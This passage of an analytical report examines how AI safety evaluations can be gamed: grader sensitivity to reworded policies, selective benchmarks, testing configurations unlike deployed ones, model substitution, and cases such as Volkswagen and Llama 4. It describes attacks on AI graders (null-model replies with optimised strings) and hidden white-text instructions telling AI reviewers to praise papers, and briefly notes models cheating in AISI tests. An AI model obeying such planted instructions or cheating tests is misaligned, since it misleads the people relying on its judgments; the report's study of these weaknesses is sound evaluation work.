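- Whatever instability remains should fall mainly on ambiguous cases.

The researchers tested four small, cheap graders on 200 to 500 records each, and later added a frontier model, GPT-5.6-sol. The policy had six rules, such as a ban on sharing user data without authorisation. Another model rewrote it in three ways: restructuring sentences, replacing words with synonyms, and moving exceptions to the front. Three people had to agree that each rewrite preserved six features of the policy, including its scope, its exceptions and the default verdict in uncertain cases.

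The table gives each grader's noise floor, based on grading each record three times under the original policy. It also gives each grader's excess flips, which are the share of verdicts that changed after each rewrite minus the noise floor. All figures are percentages.

| Grader | Noise floor | Sentences restructured | Synonyms | Exceptions moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 6.8 | 1.3 | −0.6 | 2.7 |
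| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.7 | 3.5 | 1.1 | 6.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 5.0 | 1.2 | 0.6 | 9.1 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.1 | 10.4 | 5.8 | 6.6 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 6.3 | 0.0 | −1.5 | −0.8 |

The abstract gives 9.1% as the maximum, from moving exceptions with DeepSeek-V3.2 as the grader, but Gemini 3 Flash reached 10.4% when only the sentence structure changed. GPT-5.6-sol had no excess flips, so better models may largely solve this problem, though one model is weak evidence. The checks that rewrites kept the original meaning were also imperfect. One published synonym rewrite changes "verified authorization" to "confirmed consent", which leaves it legally unclear who consented.

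Flips in opposite directions cancel out, so a high flip rate doesn't necessarily mean a lower score. A developer needs changes that push verdicts towards "safe", and the study's best example is a more lenient policy. It covered the same six subjects but replaced "must not" with "should avoid" and included an instruction to lean towards "safe" in borderline cases. Switching the four small graders from a strict policy to this one flipped between 32% and 71% of their verdicts, and 397 of the 398 flips went from "unsafe" to "safe". A developer would gain far more from this than from moving an exception, but anyone who read the policy could see that it was lenient.

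*Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (Alloula, Licini and colleagues, 2026) seems to conflict with this. The 13 graders tested were unlikely to change their verdicts when given a definition of safety that differed from the one they had learned. Perhaps instructions can shift a grader's threshold for borderline cases more easily than they can change what it counts as harmful. If so, a developer can make a grader more lenient but can't make it overlook any harm they choose.

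Rewording the policy changed some verdicts that should have been easy. Weng and colleagues counted a case as clear if its strict and lenient human labels agreed, and excess flips on clear cases ranged from 2.7% to 6.5% among the four small graders. Between 18% and 43% of all the flips they recorded fell on clear cases under rewrites that preserved the policy's meaning, but this share is weaker evidence. For two of the graders, two-thirds of the records with both labels were clear, and three of the five kinds of rewrite in the analysis preserved the meaning, so flips scattered at random would put about 40% in this group. GPT-5.6-sol's share was 31% even though rewording had no measurable effect on it.

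### Which benchmarks developers report

A developer can be just as selective about whole tests. In November 2024, *HELM Safety*, by Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues, checked which of 24 models had public results on five safety benchmarks, including HarmBench and XSTest. About half had no results, none had a complete set, and only about one in seven of the possible results was complete and current. The researchers called the benchmarks that developers reported "relatively narrow and idiosyncratic", and ran all five themselves.

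Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) still found this gap when it looked at seven leading models up to late 2025. Nearly all their developers reported results on the same few capability tests, but most of the entries for safety and related benchmarks were empty. Only Claude Opus 4.5 had results on more than two of these benchmarks, and only GPT-5.2 had one for StrongREJECT. Stanford HAI notes that developers run safety tests internally but rarely publish results on shared benchmarks.

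An empty entry is weak evidence of gaming, because the developer may never have run the test or may consider it outdated. But readers can't distinguish a developer that ran only two benchmarks from one that ran nine and published the best two, since both would leave the same entries empty.

The documents that accompany models often lack safety information. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) examined 100 model cards, the summaries that developers publish with their models. Technical categories appeared in more than 90% of them, while safety-critical categories often appeared in fewer than half. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) finds that safety sections frequently warn that a model "may generate harmful content" without explaining how the model was tested.

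### Fixing the grader before the results

The obvious remedy is to choose the grader, its prompt and the benchmarks before seeing any results. Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, recommend this for social scientists who use language models to label text. They collected 13 million labels from 18 models and used them to test 2,361 hypotheses. Some plausible choice of model and prompt produced a statistically significant difference between two groups of texts in 94.4% of the cases where there was no real difference, and some choice hid the difference in 98.1% of the cases where there was one. They also found that picking a model and prompt to get a desired result is almost impossible to detect afterwards.

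Those hypotheses were about topics such as political ideology, and a large difference in harm would be harder to hide. The 98.1% figure is still the more worrying one for safety testing, because a developer whose new model is slightly more harmful than the old one would want to hide a real difference.

*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) uses the same set of graders for every system and compares each system with a fixed reference. This stops developers from picking a grader that favors their system, but it doesn't make the graders accurate. They miss 16.4% of harmful replies and flag 37.9% of safe ones. With those error rates, a system with 10% harmful replies would have a measured rate of about 42%, and halving its harmful replies would lower the measured rate only to about 40%. MLCommons therefore warns against treating the rates as precise. Comparing a system with the reference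 cancels the grading errors common to both, but *A Coin Flip for Safety* found that graders' accuracy varies with the model that wrote the reply, and the comparison can't cancel errors that differ between the two.

A developer could try several graders on an early version of its model, then register the one that scores it most favorably before the official test. An outside evaluator should choose the grader instead, or the developer should disclose every configuration it has tried, as Baumann and colleagues also recommend. A developer that knows the grader in advance can also adapt its model's style to it, so choosing the grader before the test helps most if the developer doesn't learn which one it is until testing is over.

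The evaluator also has to keep the grader's version fixed. When Weng and colleagues repeated part of their experiment later, Gemini 3 Flash's average excess flips across the three rewrites had dropped from 7.6% to 3.2%, and they warn that companies may have updated their graders in between. They propose publishing a "Judge Card" that records the grader's version, the date, the policy, the noise floor and how unreadable verdicts were handled. The handling matters because Gemini 3 Flash returned malformed output in about a fifth of one set of comparisons, and counting such verdicts as "safe" would lower the measured rate of unsafe responses.

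The card also includes a single stability score, which is less useful. GPT-5.6-sol was less sensitive to rewording than GPT-5.4-mini but scored lower (0.54 against 0.70), because the score penalises the share of flips that fall on clear cases without subtracting noise. The ranking of graders also changed when the researchers switched to a second policy, so a card for one policy is a poor guide to how graders will perform on another.

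### Publishing the prompt and a range

Publishing the exact prompt lets outsiders spot a lenient policy and repeat the grading. Repeating the grading works best if the developer also releases the replies, at least to auditors, since newly generated replies would differ. In *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026), a study of safety filters, researchers saved the replies and had four graders score them again. The measured attack success rates depended on the grader, but the main comparisons between conditions held up. However, publishing the prompt doesn't reveal the ones the developer tried and discarded, and a reader couldn't tell from the wording of Zhang's 12 prompts which was the most lenient.

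Reporting a range over several prompts deals with that more directly. DeepSeek V3's result would be 13.3% to 37.5%, and readers would see that they shouldn't rely on any single figure. Yu and colleagues complain that safety benchmarks typically report no confidence intervals, but an ordinary interval would be too narrow here because it accounts for which requests were sampled but not for the choice of prompt. With 400 requests and a rate of 26%, it would extend only about four points either way.

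A developer can also select which prompts to include in a range. If DeepSeek had reported only the first two wordings of the claim-by-claim prompts, its range would have been 13.3% to 21.1%, which looks candid but excludes the average of all 12. Someone other than the developer should write the prompts. Using different graders as well as different prompts would also help. *ShallowDefend* (2026) reports its results under several graders because their verdicts were only moderately correlated. But graders can share the same mistakes, so the true rate may lie outside even a range reported honestly, and checking this requires human labels.

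A range also makes a pass mark harder to apply. If the limit were 20%, DeepSeek V3 would pass under three of the 12 prompts and fail under nine. The evaluator could require a pass under the strictest prompt or use the median, which is 26% here. The first rule is simple but lets one badly worded prompt decide the result. Either rule is defensible if the evaluator announces it before the test, because a developer allowed to choose afterwards could again pick the result it liked.

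## Testing a different configuration from the one users get

An evaluator who has settled on the grader, its instructions and the benchmarks can still choose which configuration of the system to test. Even if the grader labels every reply correctly, the published harmful-response rate may describe a safer system than the one people use. For example, Claude Opus 5's rate was less than half as high with the claude.ai system prompt as without it.

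Other developers should publish both rates, as Anthropic did, because people who use the developer's own app need the rate with safeguards, while programmers need the rate without them. People who download an open model also need the rate without safeguards, because they don't have to keep the developer's system prompt or filters. Outside safety testing, Meta submitted a different version of Llama 4 to a public leaderboard than the one it released.

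### Prompts, filters and settings

A model trained with a protective prompt may behave well only when that prompt is present. In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026) used three training methods to try to make a small open model, VibeThinker-3B, safer. During training, a system prompt told the model to refuse harmful requests. GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning, earned an average score of 0.855 out of 1, while the other two methods stayed below 0.80. The researchers then removed the prompt and collected eight replies to each of 200 harmful requests. The GRPO model gave unsafe replies 15.2% of the time, almost the same as the original model's 15.4%. ESPG, a method that tries small random changes to the model's weights while keeping the weights close to their starting values, lowered the rate to 9.9%.

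A developer that chose among these models by their scores with the prompt would probably have released the GRPO version, and downloaders would have received a model no safer than the original. The study doesn't show how much of the problem came from removing the prompt, because the final test also used different requests and sampling settings, and GRPO used 1,000 training prompts while the other methods used 30.

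Filters can also make the tested system differ from the one in a product. In the same study, GPT-5.5 received 1,200 requests from AILuminate, a set of hazardous prompts from MLCommons. The provider blocked 96 of them, another 115 got empty replies, and the researchers counted all 211 as safe. The unsafe rate was therefore 2.5%, compared with 3.0% among replies that contained text. The blocks protect anyone who reaches the model by the same route, but the empty replies are weaker evidence of safety. The test capped each reply at 1,024 tokens (word fragments), which a reasoning model can use up before it writes an answer. A product with a higher cap might have answered some of those requests.

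Ordinary settings can also affect safety results. Qwen3 models can answer with or without reasoning in writing first. Latif and colleagues tested four sizes of Qwen3 both ways and found more unsafe answers with reasoning turned on. The rate rose from 31.7% to 40.8% for the model with 1.7 billion parameters, but only from 18.3% to 20.0% for the largest, which could be chance. When the researchers also counted harmful content in the reasoning, the increases ranged from 5 to 13 percentage points. Commercial products usually hide this reasoning, but people who run an open model can read it, so a tester who grades only final answers would miss some of the harmful content those people see.

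Many API customers can also raise the temperature, which makes a model's word choices more random. One version of OLMo 3, an open model, gave unsafe replies to 3.0–4.1% of harmful requests at temperatures up to 1.0, but to 8.3% at 1.3. A developer that tests only at a low temperature has little evidence of how safely the model will respond to customers who choose a high one.

### What happens inside a scaffold

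A scaffold can change the words that reach the model, even if the model and the user's request stay the same. Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, put up to 2,617 questions to each of six models in four configurations:

- The direct configuration sends the question to the model once.
- ReAct lets the model reason in steps and use a calculator, a text search and a scratchpad.
- The critic configuration has a second copy of the model review the answer, after which the first copy may revise it.
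- Map-reduce splits the task into sub-questions, gives each to a separate call to the model (a worker), and combines the answers.

The questions came from four benchmarks. BBQ tests for social bias, TruthfulQA tests for common misconceptions, and a third set tests for sycophancy, which is agreeing with whatever opinion the user expresses. The fourth combines XSTest with OR-Bench and checks whether a model refuses unsafe requests but answers harmless ones that sound unsafe. The study had 60,112 scored replies after exclusions.

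The table gives the percentage of questions each model passed in the direct configuration and the change under each scaffold, in percentage points. Gemini's figures leave out sycophancy, the benchmark with the lowest scores, so its pass rate isn't comparable with the others.

| Model | Direct | ReAct | Critic | Map-reduce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 89.6 | −2.3 | −0.2 | +0.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 85.2 | −2.0 | −1.3 | −15.5 |
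| GPT-5.2 | 73.4 | −0.8 | −3.9 | −6.9 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 72.9 | −2.8 | −3.9 | −6.1 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 70.2 | +1.0 | +0.6 | −15.1 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 67.0 | +2.4 | +3.8 | +0.9 |
| All six | 75.9 | −0.8 | −0.8 | −7.3 |

ReAct and the critic made little difference on average, but map-reduce lowered the overall pass rate from 75.9% to 68.6%. It also removed most of the gap between some models. Claude Opus 4.6's lead over Llama 4 fell from 18 points in the direct configuration to less than 2 points under map-reduce. A customer who paid more for Opus because of its published safety scores and then used it in a map-reduce product would have got very little extra safety on these tests.

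Part of Opus's loss comes from the scoring. Under map-reduce, 5.7% of its multiple-choice answers were unreadable, and the study counted them as failures. Leaving them out reduces its loss on the multiple-choice tests from 14.7 points to 10.7. Gringras also built the testing software mainly with Claude Opus 4.6, which could have affected that model's results. Without Opus, the average loss from map-reduce is 5.6 points.

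To express such losses in a more concrete way, Gringras borrows a measure from medicine, the number needed to harm (NNH):

NNH = 1 / (pass rate in the direct configuration − pass rate with the scaffold)

For map-reduce, the number needed to harm (NNH) is 1/0.073, or about 14, so one more question fails for every 14 run through the scaffold. The figures for ReAct and the critic are 133 and 119. Most of these failures are wrong facts, biased guesses or flattery rather than help with a crime. The unsafe requests in XSTest provide the closest result to a harmful-response rate. Llama 4 refused 94.4% of them when asked directly and 83.2% under map-reduce, an NNH of about 9, even though its overall pass rate rose slightly.

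### When the question format changes

Much of the damage from map-reduce came from the form of the questions. Three of the four benchmarks are multiple-choice, and the workers received only their sub-questions, usually without the answer options. The final step received the original question, but by then the workers had answered different questions. In 150 traced runs, half of the tasks contained signs of answer options, yet these signs appeared in no more than five of the inputs at any worker position.

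Gringras then added the options to every worker's prompt, with an instruction to consider them, and repeated 200 questions with five models. This recovered 91% of Opus's loss on those questions and 40% of GPT-5.2's, but none of Llama 4's. The added instruction may have contributed to the recovery. Even so, most of Opus's original drop did not come from the scaffold weakening its safety training.

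A separate experiment put 220 questions to five models in both multiple-choice and open-ended form. It used three of the safety benchmarks and MMLU, a test of general knowledge. The table gives the pass rates in per cent.

| Benchmark | Multiple-choice | Open-ended |
|---|---|---|
| Bias (BBQ) | 94.3 | 99.2 |
| Sycophancy | 33.7 | 53.3 |
| TruthfulQA | 79.3 | 85.0 |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 85.4 | 76.2 |

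A developer could therefore gain almost 20 points on sycophancy by removing the answer options. The format can also change which model ranks first. GPT-5.2 led Opus 57% to 42% on the multiple-choice sycophancy questions, while Opus led 75% to 60% on the open-ended ones.

The two formats were also graded differently. A program read the multiple-choice answers, while a prompted grader judged the open-ended ones. If that grader was lenient, some of the gain is a grading error. An audit of 30 open-ended BBQ replies found no lenient verdicts, but a model carried out the audit, and 30 replies are too few to rule out a small bias. Gringras recommends publishing results in both formats. Users rarely give a chatbot a list of answers to choose from, so the open-ended result is probably more relevant for a chat product, if someone has checked the grader.

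A developer could also report only the questions that a scaffold helps with. In BBQ, some passages contain the answer and others don't, in which case the right response is that the answer can't be determined. The critic raised the pass rate on these unanswerable questions from 96.8% to 98.6%, but lowered it from 84.9% to 67.9% on questions that the passage did answer. A report limited to the unanswerable questions would describe a less biased assistant, but users would get one that often failed to give answers contained in the passage.

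### Small averages and large exceptions

The same study contains evidence that scaffolds matter little on average. The choice of scaffold explained about 0.5% of the variance in outcomes, while the choice of benchmark explained 15.1%.

The configuration can matter even though it explains only 0.5% of the variance. Each outcome is a pass or a fail, and most of the variance lies between individual questions and replies. If three configurations had the same pass rate and the fourth was seven points lower, the configuration would still explain only about half a per cent of the variance. Effects in opposite directions can also cancel out in the average. Map-reduce changed the overall sycophancy score by only 0.4 points, but it lowered Opus's score from 49.0% to 32.2% and raised Llama 4's from 11.0% to 29.8%.

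The 15.1% mostly reflects how hard the benchmarks are, since models passed 90.8% of the BBQ questions directly but only 33.8% of the sycophancy questions. Dropping sycophancy from the average would therefore be easier for a developer than changing the scaffold, and would raise the direct pass rate from 75.9% to about 84% without changing any model.

Gringras proposes a Scaffold Safety Scorecard that would make such omissions easier to see. Its rows are safety properties, its columns are configurations, and each cell gives a pass rate. The scorecard also gives each configuration's NNH, and a stamp records whether the tester registered the plan in advance, hid the models' identities from the grader and checked the grades with a second method. It deliberately has no overall score. The average over these four benchmarks had an estimated reliability of 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, with a confidence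 interval from 0 to 0.88, which is too wide to justify basing a release decision on the average.

The pass rates are more useful than the NNH, which compares each model only with itself. Under map-reduce, Opus has an NNH of about 6 and Llama 4 has none because its score didn't fall, but Opus still passed slightly more questions. A developer with a weak model could therefore advertise that its scaffold does no harm. The developer could also leave out the column for its worst configuration, so customers should look for the column that matches their own product. Gringras also recommends that auditors check that safety instructions reach every call a scaffold makes to the model.

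### Which model is answering

Even a tester who asks for the right configuration may not get it. Gringras had to discard 2,000 replies to the sycophancy questions because Gemini 2.5 Pro, not Gemini 3 Pro, had produced them. A company that hosts models also has a financial reason to send some requests to a cheaper model.

Asking a model for its name does little to identify it. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) gave three models a system prompt saying they were Llama, and most of their replies repeated the claim. Without such a prompt, models could often name their family but almost never their exact size. Classifiers trained on writing style can usually tell different models apart, but in the same study they did no better than guessing at telling models from compressed copies, which store the weights less precisely to save money.

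A statistical comparison can pick up smaller differences. The tester sends the same prompts many times to the service and to a trusted copy of the model, then measures how often the replies have the same token in the same position. The tester also repeatedly shuffles the two sets of replies together and splits them again to find out how large a difference chance alone would produce. The test worked reasonably well when every reply came from a compressed copy of a large model, but when only 20% did, it flagged a difference no more often than its 5% false-alarm rate.

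Honest services also differ from one another. Cai and colleagues sent 100 prompts to several services and to their own copies of two models with the randomness turned off, and the outputs never matched exactly. A test that doesn't allow for such differences will wrongly flag honest companies.

*API-TAIL* (2026), from TokenRhythm Technologies, describes a test that allows for them. The tester runs each reply through a trusted copy of the claimed model and records how surprising each token is, meaning how low a probability the model gave it. The score for a reply is:

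z = (total surprise − expected surprise) / standard deviation

Changing a setting such as temperature shifts the scores of all the replies together. The test finds the temperature at which the scores add up to roughly zero, then counts the replies that still score above 3. It flags the service if there are more of these than legitimate settings would produce.

With 200 requests, costing less than 16 cents, the test's false-alarm rate stayed below 7% on 26 services that appeared to be honest. When another model wrote 10% of the replies, the test detected it at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 combinations of model and request type. Two earlier methods, the comparison of token positions and the method from *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025), detected nothing at that level once the researchers made them tolerate the same honest differences. The second had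 detected compressed, fine-tuned and jailbroken models in its original evaluation.

The new test also has a serious weakness. On ordinary user requests, it never detected the substitution when 10% of the replies came from the previous release of the claimed model, as served by its developer, and it detected it only 7% of the time when 25% did. An older release is an obvious cheap substitute, and it may lack recent safety training.

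A more basic problem for safety audits is that *API-TAIL* counts a default system prompt as an honest difference. That makes sense for a customer who wants to know whether the right model is answering, but a service could drop the protective prompt used in its safety test and pass, because it would still be running the right model.

The method also requires the claimed model's weights, which outsiders don't have for closed models. Some services return the probabilities of the tokens they choose, and Cai and colleagues consider these the strongest evidence software can provide. Checking them still requires a trusted copy of the model, and several providers, including Anthropic, returned no token probabilities when the researchers looked in March 2025. According to *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026), outside auditors typically see only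 what ordinary users see and don't control the sampling or the logs.

A provider could also detect an audit and treat its prompts differently. Cai and colleagues describe a service that matches incoming prompts against known benchmarks, sends the matches to the genuine model, and sends all other prompts to a cheaper one. They present this as a threat and don't report catching anyone doing it. A service could game a safety test in the same way by adding its protective prompt only to requests it recognised from HarmBench.

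### Attestation and repeat testing

Hardware can provide firmer proof. Some recent NVIDIA chips can run a model in a sealed area that the provider cannot alter unnoticed. In a process called attestation, the chip produces a signed fingerprint of the software and weights it has loaded, which a customer can compare with the fingerprint of the version that an auditor tested. Cai and colleagues measured how much this slows a small Llama model on one chip. With 64 simultaneous requests, the chip produced about 3% less text per second and took 16% longer to begin a reply.

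The fingerprint protects a safety result only if it covers everything that affected the result. A fingerprint of the weights alone would stay the same if the provider removed the system prompt or turned off a filter. The provider also has to agree to use the hardware, and a provider that wanted to swap models would have good reason to refuse unless large customers insisted. A zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic alternative, can show that a particular model produced a reply without revealing the model's weights, but it adds substantial computation for large models.

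Repeating the safety test after release is the simplest check, and it measures the replies themselves. The tester should use an ordinary customer account, new prompts of the same kind and the same version of the grader. The test also needs enough prompts. For example, Claude Opus 5's rates were 1.46% with the consumer system prompt and 3.66% without it. To have an 80% chance of detecting the prompt's removal at the usual 5% significance level, a tester would need about 800 harmful requests before the change and 800 after.

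If the prompt disappeared for only 10% of requests, the overall rate would rise from 1.46% to 1.68%, and the tester would need about 50,000 requests each time to detect the change. When the missing safeguard affects one route, testing the app, the API and each reseller separately takes far fewer requests, because results from the other routes can't dilute the difference.

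## Documented gaming of tests outside AI safety

As of December 2026, there is no confirmed public case of a developer deliberately gaming a safety grader, although experiments show that several methods would work. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, has recorded models cheating in its tests without being told to. That is a different problem, because the developer may not have known about the cheating.

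The lack of known cases of developers gaming safety graders is weak evidence of honesty, since outsiders can't see which graders a developer tried and dropped. The public record is better for tests in other fields. It shows that people do game tests when they benefit, but not how often anyone games safety graders.

### Volkswagen's diesel cars

US regulators test a car's emissions in a laboratory by running it on rollers through a fixed schedule of speeds. In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of installing software that recognised this test. The software monitored the position of the steering wheel, the car's speed, how long the engine had been running and the air pressure. A car on rollers speeds up and slows down without anyone steering, which rarely happens on a road. When the readings matched the test, the emission controls worked fully. At other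 times the software weakened them, and the cars gave off 10 to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, which harm the lungs.

Volkswagen optimised its diesels' emissions readings in the laboratory. This let it sell the cars as clean while avoiding the costs of running the emissions controls all the time, and the exhaust harmed people who breathed it.

*Defeat Devices in AI Systems* (Ferrara, 2026) traces the discovery of Volkswagen's defeat devices to an independent study at West Virginia University, commissioned by the non-profit International Council on Clean Transportation. The researchers fitted portable instruments to three diesel cars and drove them on ordinary roads. Two Volkswagens exceeded the emissions limit by roughly 5 to 35 times. The third car, a BMW, mostly met the limit, which showed that it was achievable outside a laboratory.

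Those results came out in May 2014, but Volkswagen blamed technical faults for more than a year. It recalled cars for a software update, but when California's regulator tested them again, they still polluted too much. The company admitted what its software did only after regulators refused to approve its next diesels for sale.

Ferrara defines the legal term "defeat device" as software that detects a test and secretly changes the system's behaviour in a way that improves the result. A chatbot service that added its protective prompt only to benchmark requests would meet this definition.

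The laboratory instruments in the Volkswagen case worked correctly, so the case is much more like testing the wrong configuration than fooling a grader. The cheating was also easier to prove than most safety gaming would be, because nitrogen oxide emissions can be measured against a legal limit, while people disagree about what counts as a harmful reply. The nearest equivalent of the road test is to repeat the safety test on the released model as an ordinary customer.

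### Llama 4 on LMArena

In the Llama 4 case, the tested product also differed from the released one, but the company disclosed part of the difference. LMArena, also called Chatbot Arena, ranks chat models by visitors' votes. Each visitor types a prompt, reads replies from two unnamed models and picks the better one, and a statistical model converts the votes into scores. A model that leads another by 100 points should win about 64% of the votes between them.

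Meta announced Llama 4 Maverick, a model anyone could download, in *The Llama 4 herd* (5 April 2025). It advertised Maverick's value for money with an LMArena score of 1417, which it credited to "an experimental chat version" that ranked second. LMArena then tested the downloadable model, which ranked 32nd on 12 April, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025).

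LMArena also released more than 2,000 of the comparisons, in which the experimental version wrote longer replies with more formatting and frequent emoticons. Length and formatting may explain only part of its success, because it fell only to fifth place when LMArena adjusted for them. The rest could come from a friendlier tone, which the adjustment may not capture, or from better answers. The drop of 30 places was also less dramatic than it sounds, since many models on the leaderboard had nearly equal scores.

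In a statement quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2025), LMArena criticised Meta for not making it clearer that it had customised the model to appeal to human voters. Meta also did not say that the score did not apply to the model it was giving away. But heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* points out that the rules did not specifically forbid customised models and that Meta had put "Experimental" in the model's name. This makes the case less clear-cut than Volkswagen's, although Ferrara classes both as defeat devices. Unlike even a careful Volkswagen buyer, a careful reader of Meta's announcement could have spotted the problem.

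Ahmad Al-Dahle, Meta's head of generative AI, denied that the company had trained its models on test questions and attributed complaints about uneven quality to services still setting the models up. Neither statement explains why Meta advertised one model with another model's score.

Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, was blunter in January 2026. He told the *Financial Times* that the team "used different models for different benchmarks to give better results", according to Slashdot's *'Results Were Fudged'*. His remark fits what LMArena had found. However, he had by then fallen out with Meta over its direction, and he had said that he had almost nothing to do with its language models after the first Llama, so he was not admitting to a decision of his own.

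Meta gained a few days of good publicity. According to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*, LeCun said that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, lost confidence in everyone involved and sidelined the whole generative AI organisation.

### Choosing the best of 27 versions

Weeks after the release, *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reported that Meta had tested 27 private models on LMArena in March 2025, and that Google had tested 10 between January and March. Providers did not have to publish the scores of private models. Several of the researchers disclose that they work for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard.

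Testing many versions and publishing the best score inflates the result even if all the versions are equally good. Each score includes some luck, and the highest is likely to be a lucky one. If the scores vary independently around the same true value, with a standard error of s, then:

expected best score = true score + c × s

Here c is about 0.6 for 2 versions, 1.5 for 10, 2.0 for 27 and 2.2 for 50.

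Singh and colleagues tried this on the live leaderboard by submitting the same small model twice under different names. One copy scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models between them. LMArena objects in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the margins of error overlap, so the difference is ordinary noise. That is true, but it doesn't answer the criticism, because a provider that may withhold the lower score can present the higher one as a real improvement.

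The two sides disagree most about the size of the gain. Singh and colleagues put it at about 100 points for 10 versions in one passage and about 50 points for 20 in another, although more versions should produce a larger gain. LMArena objects in its technical reply, *Feedback on Figure 7*, that the researchers assumed how much the versions' scores would vary, and that this assumption determines the result. In the company's own simulation of identical models, the gain was about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes. By the formula above, that implies a standard error of about 5 points and a gain of about 10 points for 27 versions.

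*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) estimates a gain of 32 to 56 points for 27 versions. But its sample had only 4,676 votes in total, whereas a single model on the live leaderboard typically had about 3,500 at launch. Luck matters less when each model has more votes, so LMArena's estimate of the gain from luck alone is more believable. A gain of 10 points would raise a model's share of votes won from 50% to about 51.4%.

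Real versions of a model also differ from one another. Singh and colleagues submitted two variants of a larger model, both of which had done well in internal tests, and they scored 1059 and 1097. LMArena argues that a benchmark should help a provider find its better model, and that the advantage from luck disappears as new votes arrive after release.

The argument holds only if the votes measure what users need. New votes correct for luck, but not for an advantage gained by pleasing voters with emoticons, because the next voters may like them too.

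The same distinction applies to safety graders. Suppose a developer tests 27 versions of a model, each on a different set of 400 harmful requests, and every version gives harmful replies 20% of the time. With a perfect grader, the standard error is 2 percentage points, so the best version would score about 16% on average. Repeating the test on that version would bring the figure back to about 20%. But if one version scores well because it writes stories that the grader can't recognise as harmful, the same grader will give it a good score again. Only a different grader or a person reading the replies would reveal the problem.

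It is not known whether Meta chose the best of its 27 versions. *Hidden Measurement Error* states that Meta published only the top scorer, but it cites Singh and colleagues, who had no access to the private scores. They used a sample of the leaderboard's comparisons to infer how many models Meta was testing.

LMArena also rejects the charge of favouritism. It says any provider could test as many models as its capacity allowed, that its policy had been public since March 2024, and that it had helped Cohere test nine unreleased models in 2025. Singh and colleagues saw no private models from academic laboratories and suspect that only some providers knew about the option. In its first reply, LMArena stressed that it publishes only the score of the model a provider releases. This disappointed Willison, because a provider can still test dozens of models and release whichever scores highest.

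LMArena, the leaderboard now called Arena, tightened its rules. It promised that if a provider had tested more than 10 models in parallel, it would mark the score as provisional until it had 2,000 new votes. Its April 2026 policy requires providers to confirm in writing that the model they test is identical to the one they will release. If the two differ, Arena removes the model until it can test the public version. The rule deals with the Llama 4 problem, but a provider could still release a model it had picked for its appeal to voters.

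LMArena's human graders judged which reply they preferred, not which was harmful. Of these cases, this one is still the most similar to a developer's safety report, because an AI company chose which version of its model to test and then used the score to promote a different version.

### Replies that take over the grader

Other cases involve text aimed at an AI grader. In *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (October 2024), Zheng, Pang and colleagues tested a "null model", which returns the same reply to every prompt, on three benchmarks graded by a version of GPT-4. The reply didn't answer any question, but it imitated the layout of the grader's prompt to confuse the grader about which text to judge. It also included a string of characters that an automated search had tuned to raise the score.

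The null model achieved win rates of 86.5% on AlpacaEval 2.0, after correction for length, and 83.0% on Arena-Hard-Auto. It scored 9.55 out of 10 on MT-Bench. The researchers tuned the string without using the benchmarks' questions, so keeping the questions secret would not have prevented the attack. They built the null model to expose the weakness, and nobody gained a sale or a ranking from it.

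The grader they fooled is now about three years old, and Arena-Hard now uses newer ones. Some safety graders also resisted the simpler additions tried by Eiras et al. and Zhou et al., but neither group tested text that a search had tuned to fool the grader, so a stronger attack might still work.

A null model, which gives the same meaningless text in reply to every prompt, would also pass a safety test without deceiving the grader. Its reply is harmless even when someone asks for help with a weapon. To game a safety grader in this way, a developer would have to attach the misleading text to replies that contain harmful content, and users would see it. Anyone who read a few replies would notice something strange, but a grader that runs without human checks might not flag it.

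### Hidden instructions to AI reviewers

In July 2025 the newspaper Nikkei reported finding hidden instructions in 17 research papers from 14 institutions in eight countries, all posted online before peer review. The instructions, in white or extremely small type, told any AI reading the paper to give a positive review or to leave out negative points. Human reviewers would normally miss them, but a reviewer who pasted the paper into a chatbot would pass them on to it.

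The authors stood to gain a publication, and anyone could expose the trick by selecting the invisible text. The report documents attempts to influence reviews but doesn't show that any paper was accepted because of them.

One author, at the South Korean university KAIST, called the practice inappropriate and said the paper would be withdrawn. A professor at Waseda University in Japan defended it as a way to catch "lazy reviewers" who used AI against a conference's rules. Zhicheng Lin rejected this defence in *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* (2025) because the instructions consistently served the authors' interests. Someone who only wanted to catch a reviewer could have asked the AI to include an unusual word, whereas a request for praise catches the reviewer only if the author complains about a good review.

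ICML, one of the conferences involved, said that hidden requests for favourable reviews were scientific misconduct. It compared them to offering a bribe, which is wrong even if the reviewer isn't allowed to accept it. ICLR, another large machine-learning conference, said that for its 2026 meeting it would treat a favourable AI review obtained this way as collusion and hold both author and reviewer responsible.

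This case comes closest to gaming an automatic grader, because the people being assessed wrote text specifically to influence the AI assessing them. A chatbot's developer would find it harder to hide such text from users, who read the same reply as the grader. Hiding it would be easier in the records of AI agents, which can run to thousands of lines that no customer reads.

ICML's organisers later used the same method. They hid instructions in the papers submitted to the 2026 conference that told an AI to include particular phrases in its review, then looked for those phrases in reviews by people who had agreed not to use AI. They rejected nearly 500 papers submitted by reviewers who had broken that agreement.

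## Laws and incentives in safety compliance testing

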